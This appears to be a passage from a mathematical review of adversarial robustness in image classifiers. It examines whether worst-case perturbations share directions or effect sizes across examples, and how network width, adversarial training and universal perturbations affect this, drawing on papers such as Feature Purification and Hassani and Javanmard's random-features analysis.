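*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial perturbations have low rank. The rank here is that of a single image, so this is a different result from the rapidly falling singular values of boundary normals. Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of 1,000 images as a matrix of pixels and measured how much an attack changed its singular values. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero. When they kept just the top 20% of singular values, the median length of the perturbations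 rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

A perturbation with low rank in this sense has a simple spatial pattern. Vertical stripes and horizontal stripes both have rank 1, yet they can be perpendicular as perturbations. The theoretical argument also concerns one image at a time. To first order, a perturbation is a combination of the gradients of the class outputs, so it lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. That subspace can be different for every image.

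The attack that Liu and colleagues built on this finding is more relevant to similarity across images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs, on gradients from a different network and a separate set of images. They then took an attack that uses only the target network's output scores and restricted it to perturbations the autoencoder can produce. On ImageNet, the median perturbation length fell from 10.55 to about 4. Gradients at different images must have enough in common for a single compressed description to help, though some of what they share may just be smoothness.

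### What width changes

Wider networks could be easier to perturb without their perturbations being more alike. For example, doubling a network's output doubles the effect size of every perturbation but leaves the perturbations' directions unchanged.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied how easily networks of different widths can be perturbed. They trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at three widths, using standard adversarial training and a variant called TRADES. TRADES adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the change in the output under perturbation. They measured stability, which is the share of test images whose prediction an attack cannot change, whether or not the prediction is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both stable and correct. The results for TRADES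 were:

| Relative width | Accuracy without attack ($\lambda=6$) | Stability ($\lambda=6$) | Robust accuracy ($\lambda=6$) | Best $\lambda$ | Robust accuracy at best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

At the same $\lambda$, the wider networks were more accurate but slightly less stable, and they needed a larger penalty to reach their best robust accuracy. With standard adversarial training, stability fell more steeply, from 66.5% at the smallest width to 61.6% at the largest.

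To explain this, Wu and colleagues prove that in lazily trained networks the length of the input gradient is at most of order $\sqrt{NH}$, where $N$ is the width and $H$ the depth. This is only an upper limit, and it depends on how the weights are scaled. Bubeck and colleagues, for example, scale theirs so that the gradient's length does not grow with width. But Wu and colleagues also measured larger gradients in wider networks during adversarial training, which supports their explanation. All these results concern the gradients' length, which can increase whether the angles between gradients grow, shrink or stay the same.

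Nobody seems to have published a plot of how the similarity between different examples' perturbations changes with width in adversarially trained networks. Vardi and colleagues came closest in varying width, from 100 to 8,000, but they used ordinary training on synthetic data and measured the perturbation length needed along one fixed direction. Wu and colleagues trained adversarially at several widths but did not compare directions across images. Networks like theirs would be enough for a first test, in which one would compute input gradients for many test images at each width, compare them only within the same pair of classes, and report the cosines and the spread in effect size. If trained networks behaved like random ones, the typical cosine would stay the same as width grew and only its fluctuations would shrink.

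## Does adversarial training keep the perturbations alike?

Proofs that worst-case perturbations share a direction mostly cover random networks or networks trained on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial training makes the most harmful directions less harmful, so it could remove what the perturbations have in common. It appears to do so in several models and experiments, although the outcome depends on the data and on the norm used to measure perturbation size.

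### Two opposing expectations

If adversarial training barely moves the hidden weights, the lazy-regime results still apply. The shared part of the input gradient then remains, and gradients at perpendicular inputs still have a cosine similarity of about $1/2$.

The loss gives a reason to expect the opposite. For squared loss and a small Euclidean budget, the robust loss on example $i$ is approximately

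$$\big(|f(x_i)-y_i|+\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\big)^2 .$$

Adversarial training penalises the length of the gradient at every training example. The part of the gradient that the examples share adds to this length at each one, so shrinking it lowers the penalty on all of them at once. An attacker would then have to rely on directions that differ from one example to the next.

But the network also has to fit the labels, and for that it needs some gradient. A short calculation shows how much. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$. To output $y_i$ at $x_i$, its gradient must have a component of length $1/\|x_i\|$ along $x_i$, and the shortest gradient that does this is

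$$\nabla f(x_i)=\frac{y_i\,x_i}{\|x_i\|^2}.$$

If a network reached this ideal at every example, the cosine between two gradients would be $y_iy_j$ times the cosine between the two inputs. This is zero for perpendicular inputs, down from $1/2$ in a random network. Suppose instead that each input is a signal $y_iu$ plus noise, where $u$ is the same for all examples and the noise vectors are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other. The cosine between gradients is then the signal's share of the input's squared length, which is $1/2$ if signal and noise are equally long and 0.9 if the signal is three times as long. Under a gradient penalty, perturbations should therefore stay alike when the same direction indicates the label in every example, and differ when that direction varies between examples.

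### The kernel moves

The expectation from lazy training fails for the networks that Loo, Hasani and colleagues tested in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022). A finite network's tangent kernel, computed from its current weights, stays constant only if training is lazy. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs and tracked the kernel on 500 training images. Adversarial perturbations could change each input value by at most 4/255 of the pixel range.

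In both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels were different. When Loo and colleagues switched from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start.

They also froze the kernel at various stages and trained a model linear in the kernel's features. Adversarial training on the kernel of the random starting weights failed, reaching 10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (chance level) and 6% under attack. The same procedure on the kernel of an ordinarily trained network reached 85% on clean images and 76% under attack. Standard adversarial training, with nothing frozen, reached 82% and 52%. The 76% may be too high, because the attack was designed for ordinary networks and a stronger one might exist for linearised models.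 Adversarial examples computed from the starting kernel did not transfer to fully trained networks at all, so the angles between gradients in a random network are a poor guide to those in a trained one.

The success with a frozen, learned kernel also shows that robustness can come from reweighting existing features. Reweighting alone can change how similar the perturbations are, because some output weights in a wide random features model cancel the shared part of the gradient.

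None of these measurements compares input gradients across images, and the kernel can change a lot while the worst-case directions stay equally similar. Loo and colleagues found visible changes in what the kernel responds to. They generated images that match its leading eigenvectors, and these looked like noise before training, showed edges after ordinary training and resembled recognisable classes after adversarial training. Loo and colleagues take this as support for feature purification, a theory that specifies which direction adversarial training removes.

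### Removing a direction that all inputs share

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study inputs built from a few components. Each input is $x=Mz+\xi$, where the columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of $M$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $\xi$ is noise, and only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero. The label is the sign of $w^\star\cdot z$, and all entries of $w^\star$ have similar size. The network has two layers, ReLU activations with negative biases, fixed output weights and slightly more neurons than input dimensions.

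They prove that ordinary training from random weights yields an accurate classifier whose neurons are almost, but not quite, clean detectors of single components. Up to constants and small powers of $d$, a typical neuron has the weights

$$w_i\approx w^\star_j M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, is nearly the same vector in every neuron and lies along $Mw^\star$. It builds up because each gradient descent step adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and $Mw^\star$ always does. Ordinary inputs contain few components and hardly overlap with the mixture, so it barely affects clean accuracy and ordinary training does not remove it.

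A perturbation along $-y\,Mw^\star$ overlaps with the mixture in every active neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a small step in this direction changes the prediction on almost every input. Apart from the label's sign, the direction is the same for every input and all starting weights, so the same perturbation also fools other networks trained independently on such data.

We can roughly estimate how much this direction contributes to each input's gradient by setting all the constants to 1, giving each component one neuron, and taking $d=3{,}072$, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. The theorems' main example has $k=d^{0.36}\approx18$. The gradient at an input is the sum of the weights of its 18 active neurons. The individual components of these weights add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$, and their mixtures add up to one of length about $18^2/\sqrt{3072}\approx5.8$. The cosine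 between the gradients at two unrelated inputs is therefore about 0.68. The ratio of the second length to the first grows like $d^{0.04}$, so the common direction dominates only in extremely high dimensions.

If training removes the mixtures, only the components present in each input are left. Two inputs with 18 components each have about 0.1 components in common on average, so the cosine between their perturbations falls to $k/d$, or 0.006. Removing the mixtures turns each neuron by only about 18 degrees. A common direction can therefore be a small part of every neuron and still make up most of the network's input gradient.

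Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes an ordinarily trained network robust while changing only a vanishing fraction of the total squared weight. If training uses one-step gradient perturbations, the network withstands almost all perturbations of Euclidean length up to about $1/\sqrt k$, including those found by stronger attacks. They don't determine the final weights exactly, but their robustness guarantee implies that the mixture no longer has much effect on the output. The cosine of 0.006 is the value expected if the mixture were gone completely.

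Their experiments support this. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to more than 42%, while most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. The perturbations became sparser and looked more like actual images.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a lower bound that is consistent with the failure of the frozen starting kernel. On data of this kind, no classifier built on the network's tangent kernel at random weights does better than random guessing under attack, even when the perturbations are far smaller than those the adversarially trained network withstands. The trained network uses its negative biases to ignore many tiny signals at once, which such a classifier cannot do.

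### Directions shared only within a class

With several classes, the perturbations can share a direction within each class rather than across the whole data set. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models an image as a collection of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in most of them. All the features are perpendicular to one another.

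In ordinary training, a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly the weak, non-robust features. An attacker can then replace the weak feature of the true class with that of another class. Since most patches carry the weak feature, two images from the same class have nearly identical perturbations if the attacks aim at the same wrong class. Perturbations with no classes in common are perpendicular.

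Li and Li prove that adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. Their theorems don't cover the similarity of the remaining perturbations, but their set-up suggests that these perturbations can differ greatly even between images of the same class. The activation is almost flat near zero, so a network that relies on a robust feature has a sizeable gradient only in the few patches that contain it. If those patches are in different places in two images, the gradients hardly overlap.

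### A wide network with a different direction for each signal

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) gives the clearest counterexample to the idea that width keeps perturbations alike. In its simplest form, each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen uniformly at random, equals the label, $1$ or $-1$, and the other nine coordinates are zero.

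For ordinary training they prove a result about infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks. It builds on earlier work showing that gradient descent, if it converges, reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin. Shah and colleagues show that one such classifier has gradients of equal size on all five signal coordinates and zero on the rest. In fact, its gradient at every input lies along

$$z=(1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0),$$

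so its Euclidean worst-case perturbations for small budgets are perfectly aligned up to sign. The theorem allows for slight noise but establishes only that such a classifier exists, and there may be others with the same margin.

This classifier is fragile. When scaled to output $1$ or $-1$ on the data, it equals $z\cdot x$ between those values, so changing each of the five coordinates by 0.2 can bring the output to zero. Shah and colleagues trained against perturbations of up to 0.35 in each coordinate. Perturbations that large would make the aligned classifier get every example wrong, so adversarial training must produce a different classifier to succeed.

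They conjecture that it finds a network with a separate pair of neurons for each signal coordinate. Up to a constant factor, its output is

$$\tilde f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)\big].$$

A coordinate has no effect until its absolute value exceeds $1/3$. At a clean example, only the neuron for that example's signal coordinate is active, so the gradient points along that coordinate. Two examples have the same gradient direction if they share a signal coordinate, which happens one time in five, and perpendicular directions otherwise. The effect size is the same for all examples.

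The published evidence for this picture has several parts of unequal strength:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Some largest-margin classifier for ordinary training weights all signal coordinates equally | Proved, at infinite width |
| The gradient of $\tilde f$ points to each example's own signal coordinate | Proved |
| $\tilde f$ is a largest-margin classifier for adversarial training | Conjectured |
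| Adversarially trained networks have gradients that pick out the signal coordinate | Observed at width 10,000 |
| Neurons aligned with one coordinate have large output weights, and most biases are negative | Observed at width 50,000 |

The run at width 50,000 therefore tests the conjecture only indirectly, through two of its consequences. The smaller network, which is still a thousand times wider than its input, provides more direct evidence.

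The conjecture also needs a correction. Shah and colleagues state it for budgets close to 0.5, but $\tilde f$ fails under attack once the budget passes 0.4. At a budget of 0.5, the signal neuron's output drops to 0.5, and the other four coordinates can each add 0.5 in the wrong direction. The printed constants suit a budget of $1/3$. If the threshold rises with the budget, the same design works for any budget below 0.5. That is the limit for every classifier on this data.

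Whether examples share a worst-case perturbation also depends on the norm. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.3, the worst-case perturbation of $\tilde f$ moves only the example's own signal coordinate, and a perturbation spread evenly over all five has just 45% of the effect. Under a largest-coordinate budget of 0.3, an attacker can move all five coordinates by 0.3 at once. Only the change to the example's signal coordinate has any effect, and it is as large as the budget allows, so $-0.3\,y\,z$ is a worst-case perturbation for every example. The counterexample therefore makes the gradients and the worst-case Euclidean perturbations differ between examples with different signal coordinates, but it leaves a common worst case under the largest-coordinate norm, which Shah and colleagues used for training.

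### Evidence from images

Shah and colleagues built an image version of the same problem. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other is a fixed pattern that carries no information. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. The ordinary networks had large gradients in both blocks, but the adversarially trained networks had gradients concentrated on the digit. Their gradients for a digit at the top and a digit at the bottom therefore hardly overlap.

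When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients of ordinary networks stayed there too. The large gradients in the empty block must therefore have come from other training images that had their digit there. This means an ordinary network's gradient at one image includes features of other images, and adversarial training suppresses those features.

No one knows in advance which pixels matter in real photographs, so researchers tested the gradients indirectly. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, kept either the highest- or the lowest-ranked ones, and trained new networks on what was left. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the gradients of ordinary fully connected networks in most cases separated useful pixels from useless ones no better than the gradients of a linear model, which are the same for every image. The gradients of adversarially trained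 networks did better. This suggests that they carry information about the individual image, though a better ranking shared by all images could also explain part of the gain.

### Training against one shared perturbation

Another way to find out what perturbations have in common is to force examples to share one. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replace the separate searches of standard adversarial training with a single search for the whole data set:

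$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

For any fixed weights, this maximum is at most the average of the separate maxima, because each $\delta_i$ could equal the best shared $\delta$. It is also at least the ordinary loss, since $\delta=0$ is allowed.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, fill in the steps between the two objectives. They split each batch into groups of $s$ examples and find one perturbation per group. Let $R_s$ be the resulting average loss. If each group of $2s$ consists of two groups of $s$, both halves can use the larger group's perturbation, so

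$$R_1\ge R_2\ge R_4\ge\cdots .$$

$R_1$ is the standard adversarial loss. If the search is exact, every $R_s$ is on average at least as large as the loss under a universal perturbation. Finding the group perturbations takes about as much computation as finding separate ones, and much less than computing a true universal perturbation from scratch for every batch.

The gap between $R_1$ and the shared loss does not measure the angle between perturbations, because a shared perturbation must also have the same sign for every example. In the linear model with $w=(3,4)$, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and two examples with residuals $1$ and $-1$, the average squared loss is 1 without an attack and 12.25 with separate perturbations. With one shared vector it is at most 7.25, because the vector shifts both residuals in the same direction and they have opposite signs. The two worst-case perturbations still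 lie on the same line, and the gap would vanish if the attacker could choose the sign by class.

Training against a shared perturbation also requires capping the loss on each example, which both groups do. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without a cap an attacker can raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong on a few examples and leaving the rest alone. Shafahi and colleagues also keep one perturbation throughout training and update it once per step, instead of restarting the search for every batch. This takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training.

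Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, share perturbations for a different purpose, which is to train classifiers that still work when the style or background of the images changes. They use one perturbation for each domain, such as photographs or sketches. In one method, it is a weighted average of several perturbations. Averaging vectors within the budget gives another vector within the budget, so the exact maximum is the same as for a single free perturbation per domain, and only the search for it differs. In the other method, the perturbation is a product of two thin matrices, which restricts it to simple spatial patterns and can lower the maximum.

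In experiments by Wang and colleagues, standard adversarial training raised average accuracy on unfamiliar domains only from 71.1% to 71.2% across four data sets. On one of these, NICO, training with one perturbation per domain held up better than standard adversarial training as the perturbation budget grew. They attribute this to backgrounds and styles that recur throughout a domain. Their methods force examples to share a perturbation, so the results don't show that the worst-case perturbations for individual examples were alike.

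### What robustness to one attack says about the other

A network that withstands every perturbation within a budget also withstands every universal one of that size. The reverse does not follow, and Shafahi and colleagues found large differences in practice. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under a universal attack | Accuracy under separate attacks |
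|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one-step search | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, seven-step search | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Adversarial training weakened the universal attack far more than the separate attacks. The universal attack did about 90% as much damage as the separate attacks on the ordinary network, but only about 3% as much on the network trained with a seven-step search. It lowered that network's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, while the separate attacks lowered it by 41.5.

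The fixed sign cannot easily explain such a drop. In a balanced two-class linear model, a single vector still fools all the vulnerable examples in one class, about half of the total. With ten classes, that share could be lower, and a better search might find a stronger universal perturbation. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with one dominant direction in the adversarially trained network. However, comparing success rates would not reveal a shared component too weak to change many predictions.

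Universal training gave the best protection against universal attacks but much less against separate ones. When Shafahi and colleagues updated the shared perturbation with the optimiser Adam instead of the sign of the gradient, accuracy under universal attack barely changed, at 91.6%, but accuracy under separate attacks fell to 2.6%. Two networks can therefore be almost equally robust to universal perturbations but differ widely in their robustness to separate ones.

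Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by a threshold, the smallest budget, on the same pixel scale, at which a universal perturbation makes a network misclassify 75% of images. An undefended ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.3% and a threshold of 14.9. At a clean accuracy of about 90%, standard adversarial training raised the threshold to 38.1, and training with perturbations shared across groups of 64 images raised it to 44.1. Standard adversarial training, which doesn't share perturbations between images, therefore provided most of the protection against universal perturbations.

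They found a clearer trade-off in labelling street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They chose two defended networks that performed similarly on clean images and searched for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded. A targeted attack had to make the network output the labels for a chosen, unrelated scene.

| Attack | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | Groups of five |
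|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, targeted | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |

The two networks differed in training budget as well as in sharing. The budget was 8 for standard training and 30 for the groups of five. The values are upper bounds, since a better search could succeed with a smaller budget.

Mummadi and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a difference between the two kinds of perturbation. A perturbation made for one image both adds patterns from the target scene and erases features of the original, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges of the next image will be. Training with universal perturbations therefore protects mostly against added patterns and leaves the network more exposed to changes that erase an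 image's own features.

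## How does similarity simplify the robust training problem?

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the loss contains a separate search for each training example's worst-case perturbation, and the result of each search depends on the weights. If all these perturbations had the same effect size, one number could replace all the searches, even if the perturbations pointed in different directions. Hassani and Javanmard prove that the effect sizes become equal in the limit for the random features model, and they use this to calculate the exact error of an adversarially trained network.

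The analysis first appeared in January 2022. Hassani and Javanmard published a revised version in the *Annals of Statistics* in April 2024, and its abstract describes the same setting and conclusion. The proof steps and simulations below are from the 2022 version.

### The setting

The training inputs $x_i$ are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise:

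$$y_i=\beta\cdot x_i+\xi_i .$$

The vector $\beta$ has length 1, and the noise $\xi_i$ has variance $\tau^2$. The network is the random features model from before, with $N$ neurons, hidden weight vectors $w_\ell$ and trained output weights $\theta$. The activation is the ReLU minus the constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Subtracting this constant makes each neuron's average output zero and doesn't affect the input gradient.

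Training minimises the average squared loss under Euclidean perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$. The goal is to predict the robust error, the expected squared loss on a new example after a worst-case perturbation. The number of examples $n$, the width $N$ and the dimension $d$ grow in proportion, while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed.

The inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, so the perturbation budget becomes tiny relative to the input as $d$ grows. But a perturbation of size 1 can still change the signal $\beta\cdot x$ by 1, which is one standard deviation. The perturbation doesn't change the label, so even a model that reproduces $\beta\cdot x$ exactly is vulnerable.

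For technical reasons, Hassani and Javanmard add a small penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\zeta}{2}\Big(\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\sqrt{\log d}}{d}\Big(\sum_\ell\theta_\ell\Big)^2\Big),$$

and let $\zeta$ go to zero after $d$ has gone to infinity.

### Few neurons switch

The linear formula for the worst case is exact only if no neuron switches on or off. In a wide network some neurons always switch, but the proof shows they are too few to matter.

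A neuron can switch only if its input $w_\ell\cdot x$ starts near zero or the perturbation changes it a lot. Hassani and Javanmard set the threshold at $d^{-1/3}$. Each neuron's input follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so a fraction of about $0.8\,d^{-1/3}$ of the neurons, or on the order of $d^{2/3}$ neurons, start within that distance of zero.

The perturbation can also change at most about $\varepsilon^2d^{2/3}$ neurons by more than $d^{-1/3}$. This is because the squared changes $(w_\ell\cdot\delta)^2$ add up to $\|W\delta\|^2$, where $W$ is the matrix of hidden weights, and this sum is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$.

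By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the neurons that might switch can alter the output by at most the largest output weight, times the square root of their number, times $\|W\delta\|$. The largest output weight is of order $1/\sqrt d$ and the square root is of order $d^{1/3}$, so up to logarithmic factors the product is of order $d^{-1/6}$. The result is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|y-f(x+\delta)|=|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\,\|W^\top D(x)\,\theta\|+O\!\Big(\frac{\log d}{d^{1/6}}\Big),$$

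where $D(x)$ marks the active neurons, as before. The norm on the right is the length of the input gradient, which is the effect size.

This argument fails if a few neurons have most of the output weight, so Hassani and Javanmard also show that training spreads the weight across many neurons. They imagine adding one more neuron to a trained network. Its direction is random and independent of everything the network has learned, so its output is almost uncorrelated with the remaining errors. The loss therefore has a slope of only about $\sqrt{\log d/d}$ in the new neuron's output weight. The added penalty then keeps that weight to the same order, and by symmetry this holds for every neuron.

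### Nearly equal effect sizes

The loss now contains $n$ effect sizes, $\eta_i=\|W^\top D(x_i)\,\theta\|$, one for each training example. For fixed weights, $\eta_i^2$ is a sum over many neurons whose states are only weakly related, so it stays close to its average over random inputs. Hassani and Javanmard bound the probability that it differs from this average by more than $\gamma$:

$$\Pr\big(|\eta_i^2-\mathbb E\,\eta_i^2|\ge\gamma\big)\le \frac{c\,\log^6 d}{d\,\gamma^2}.$$

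Here too the output weight must be spread over many neurons. If a single neuron had all of it, the effect size would be 1 on the inputs that activate that neuron and 0 on the rest.

The 2022 proof of the bound splits each neuron's on/off state into a constant $\tfrac12$, a part proportional to the neuron's input, and a remainder. The constant produces the shared part of the gradient. The proof treats the remainder's contribution to the gradient as vanishing, but its calculation of the squared length omits the product of each neuron with itself. These products add about $0.09\,\|\theta\|^2$, which does not vanish. The effect sizes still concentrate, because the remainder has nearly the same length for every example. But its direction changes between examples, so the gradients are less alike than the proof implies.

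The trained weights depend on the data, so they might be exactly the ones for which the effect sizes vary most. The bound therefore has to hold for all allowed weights at once, which it does if a small share of examples may be exceptions. For fixed weights, the chance that one example is an exception is roughly $1/d$. The chance that a fraction $1/\sqrt{\log d}$ of all $n$ examples are exceptions is then about $e^{-n\sqrt{\log d}}$, up to smaller factors. This is small enough for a union bound over a fine grid of possible weight vectors, even though the number of grid points is exponential in the width.

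All but a vanishing fraction of the effect sizes are therefore close to a common value, which Hassani and Javanmard write as $\|J\theta\|$. Putting this value in place of every $\eta_i$ gives the simplified loss

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\varepsilon\|J\theta\|\big)^2 ,$$

apart from the small added penalty. They prove that the weights that minimise this loss converge to those that minimise the original one.

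The simplified loss contains no inner maximisation. Multiplying out the square shows what has replaced it. With $r_i$ for the residuals, twice the simplified loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|J\theta\|\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|J\theta\|^2 .$$

Adversarial training thus acts like ordinary regression with a penalty on $\|J\theta\|$, and the penalty is stronger when the residuals are larger.

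### A worked example

A network simple enough to calculate by hand shows that the effect sizes can agree when the directions do not. Let there be one neuron for each input coordinate, all with the same output weight:

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2d}\;\sum_{\ell=1}^d\mathrm{ReLU}(x_\ell).$$

If $k$ coordinates of $x$ are positive, the gradient has $k$ entries equal to $\sqrt{2/d}$, and the effect size is $\sqrt{2k/d}$. Its square averages 1 over Gaussian inputs, so the common value is 1.

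For $d=2$, this is the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ from the start of the report. Its effect size is 0, 1 or 1.41, depending on the signs of the coordinates, so a common value would be a poor approximation. For $d=100$, $k$ is between 40 and 60 for about 95% of inputs, which puts their effect sizes between 0.89 and 1.10. For $d=10{,}000$, about 95% of inputs have effect sizes between 0.99 and 1.01.

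The following table compares the losses of four examples for $d=100$ and a budget of 0.5, using the linear formula for each perturbation:

| Active neurons | Residual | Effect size | Loss with its own effect size | Loss with the common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1.0 | 0.938 | 2.158 | 2.250 |
| 48 | −2.0 | 0.980 | 6.200 | 6.250 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.000 |
| 57 | −0.3 | 1.068 | 0.695 | 0.640 |
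| Average | | | 2.516 | 2.535 |

The loss on a single example is off by up to 8%, but the errors partly cancel, so the average loss is off by less than 1%. If the numbers of active neurons are equally unusual at $d=10{,}000$, the average is off by less than 0.1%.

The linear formula is also inexact. At $d=100$, a step of length 0.5 against the gradient moves each active coordinate by about 0.07 and switches off about three of the 50 or so active neurons. The output then falls by about 3% less than the formula predicts. At $d=10{,}000$ the difference is about 0.3%.

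Two independent inputs share about half of their active neurons, so the cosine between their gradients is about $1/2$, both at $d=100$ and at $d=10{,}000$. Growing the network makes the effect sizes equal but leaves the directions about 60 degrees apart.

The simplification requires worst-case perturbations to have similar effect sizes as well as a shared direction. In the earlier function, with slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 3 for negative ones, all worst-case perturbations lie on one line, but their effect sizes differ. If both kinds of input are equally common, residuals of 1 and a budget of 0.5 give losses of 2.25 and 6.25, which average 4.25. Using the root-mean-square effect size of 2.24 for every example gives 4.49 instead, an error of nearly 6% that remains however many examples there are.

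In the random features model, the theorem holds even when $W^\top\theta=0$, so the simplified loss is still correct in the limit although the gradients at independent inputs are nearly perpendicular.

### What the common penalty measures

The matrix $J$ comes from averaging the squared effect size over inputs. For a given input,

$$\eta^2=\sum_{\ell,m}\theta_\ell\,\theta_m\,(w_\ell\cdot w_m)\,\mathbb 1\{\text{neurons }\ell\text{ and }m\text{ are both active}\},$$

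where the last factor is 1 if both neurons are active and 0 otherwise. Averaging replaces this factor with the probability that a random input activates both neurons. By the half-circle argument from before, now with two neurons and one input, this probability depends only on the angle between the weight vectors. The average is therefore $\theta^\top J^2\theta=\|J\theta\|^2$, with

$$(J^2)_{\ell m}=(w_\ell\cdot w_m)\,\frac{\pi-\arccos(w_\ell\cdot w_m)}{2\pi}.$$

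On the diagonal, the inner product is 1 and the probability is $1/2$, so each entry is $1/2$. Off the diagonal, the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and the probability is close to $1/4$. More precisely, writing $\rho$ for the inner product, the entry is $\rho/4+\rho^2/2\pi$ plus much smaller terms. If the $\rho^2$ terms are negligible, then

$$J^2\approx\tfrac14\big(WW^\top+I\big).$$

As before, these terms nearly cancel unless the output weights have a large common mean. Together they add about

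$$\frac{1}{2\pi d}\Big(\sum_\ell\theta_\ell\Big)^2$$

to $\|J\theta\|^2$. If all output weights were equal, with nine neurons per input dimension, this would nearly quadruple the value that the approximation gives. The approximation therefore needs the sum of the output weights to be much smaller than $\sqrt d$. The second term of the added penalty enforces this condition.

The 2022 version states that the two matrices are close in operator norm, a stronger claim that would make the approximation hold for every $\theta$ of bounded length. That can't be right, because the extra term alone has a norm of about $N/(2\pi d)$, which does not shrink as the network grows. The final formula is not affected, because it depends on $J$ only through averages over all $N$ eigenvalues, and an extra term along a single direction does not change those averages in the limit.

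With the condition in place,

$$\|J\theta\|^2\approx\tfrac14\|W^\top\theta\|^2+\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared length of the gradient's shared part, and the second is the typical squared length of its sample-specific part. The shared part $\tfrac12W^\top\theta$ is the slope of the network's linear piece, so the network uses it to fit $\beta$. The sample-specific part doesn't help fit a linear target, but an attacker can still exploit it.

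Width can reduce this second cost. If the network has more neurons than input dimensions, many choices of $\theta$ give the linear piece the correct slope $\beta$. A standard random-matrix calculation shows that the smallest such $\theta$ has

$$\|J\theta\|^2\approx 1+\frac{1}{N/d-1}.$$

The effect size is about 1.22 with three neurons per dimension and 1.02 with 30, compared with 1 for the target itself. A wide network can therefore represent the target with almost no extra vulnerability, but training on a limited number of noisy examples may not find weights that do this.

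### Replacing the features with Gaussian ones

The simplified loss still depends on the neurons' outputs $\sigma(w_\ell\cdot x_i)$, which are nonlinear functions of the inputs. Hassani and Javanmard show that Gaussian features can stand in for them. They write the activation as

$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12 z+\mu\,\sigma_\perp(z),\qquad \mu=\sqrt{\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}}\approx0.30,$$

where $\sigma_\perp$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $z$ when $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. They then replace the values $\sigma_\perp(w_\ell\cdot x)$ with independent Gaussian noise $u$. The new features are

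$$g=\tfrac12Wx+\mu\,u .$$

The proof starts with Gaussian features for every training example and puts the original features back one example at a time. Hassani and Javanmard show that each replacement shifts the minimum of the loss by much less than $1/n$, so the total shift after $n$ replacements vanishes. They adapt a method by Hu and Lu, whose theorem requires a smooth, odd activation, so it does not cover the ReLU.

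The residual on a new example is now a Gaussian number with variance

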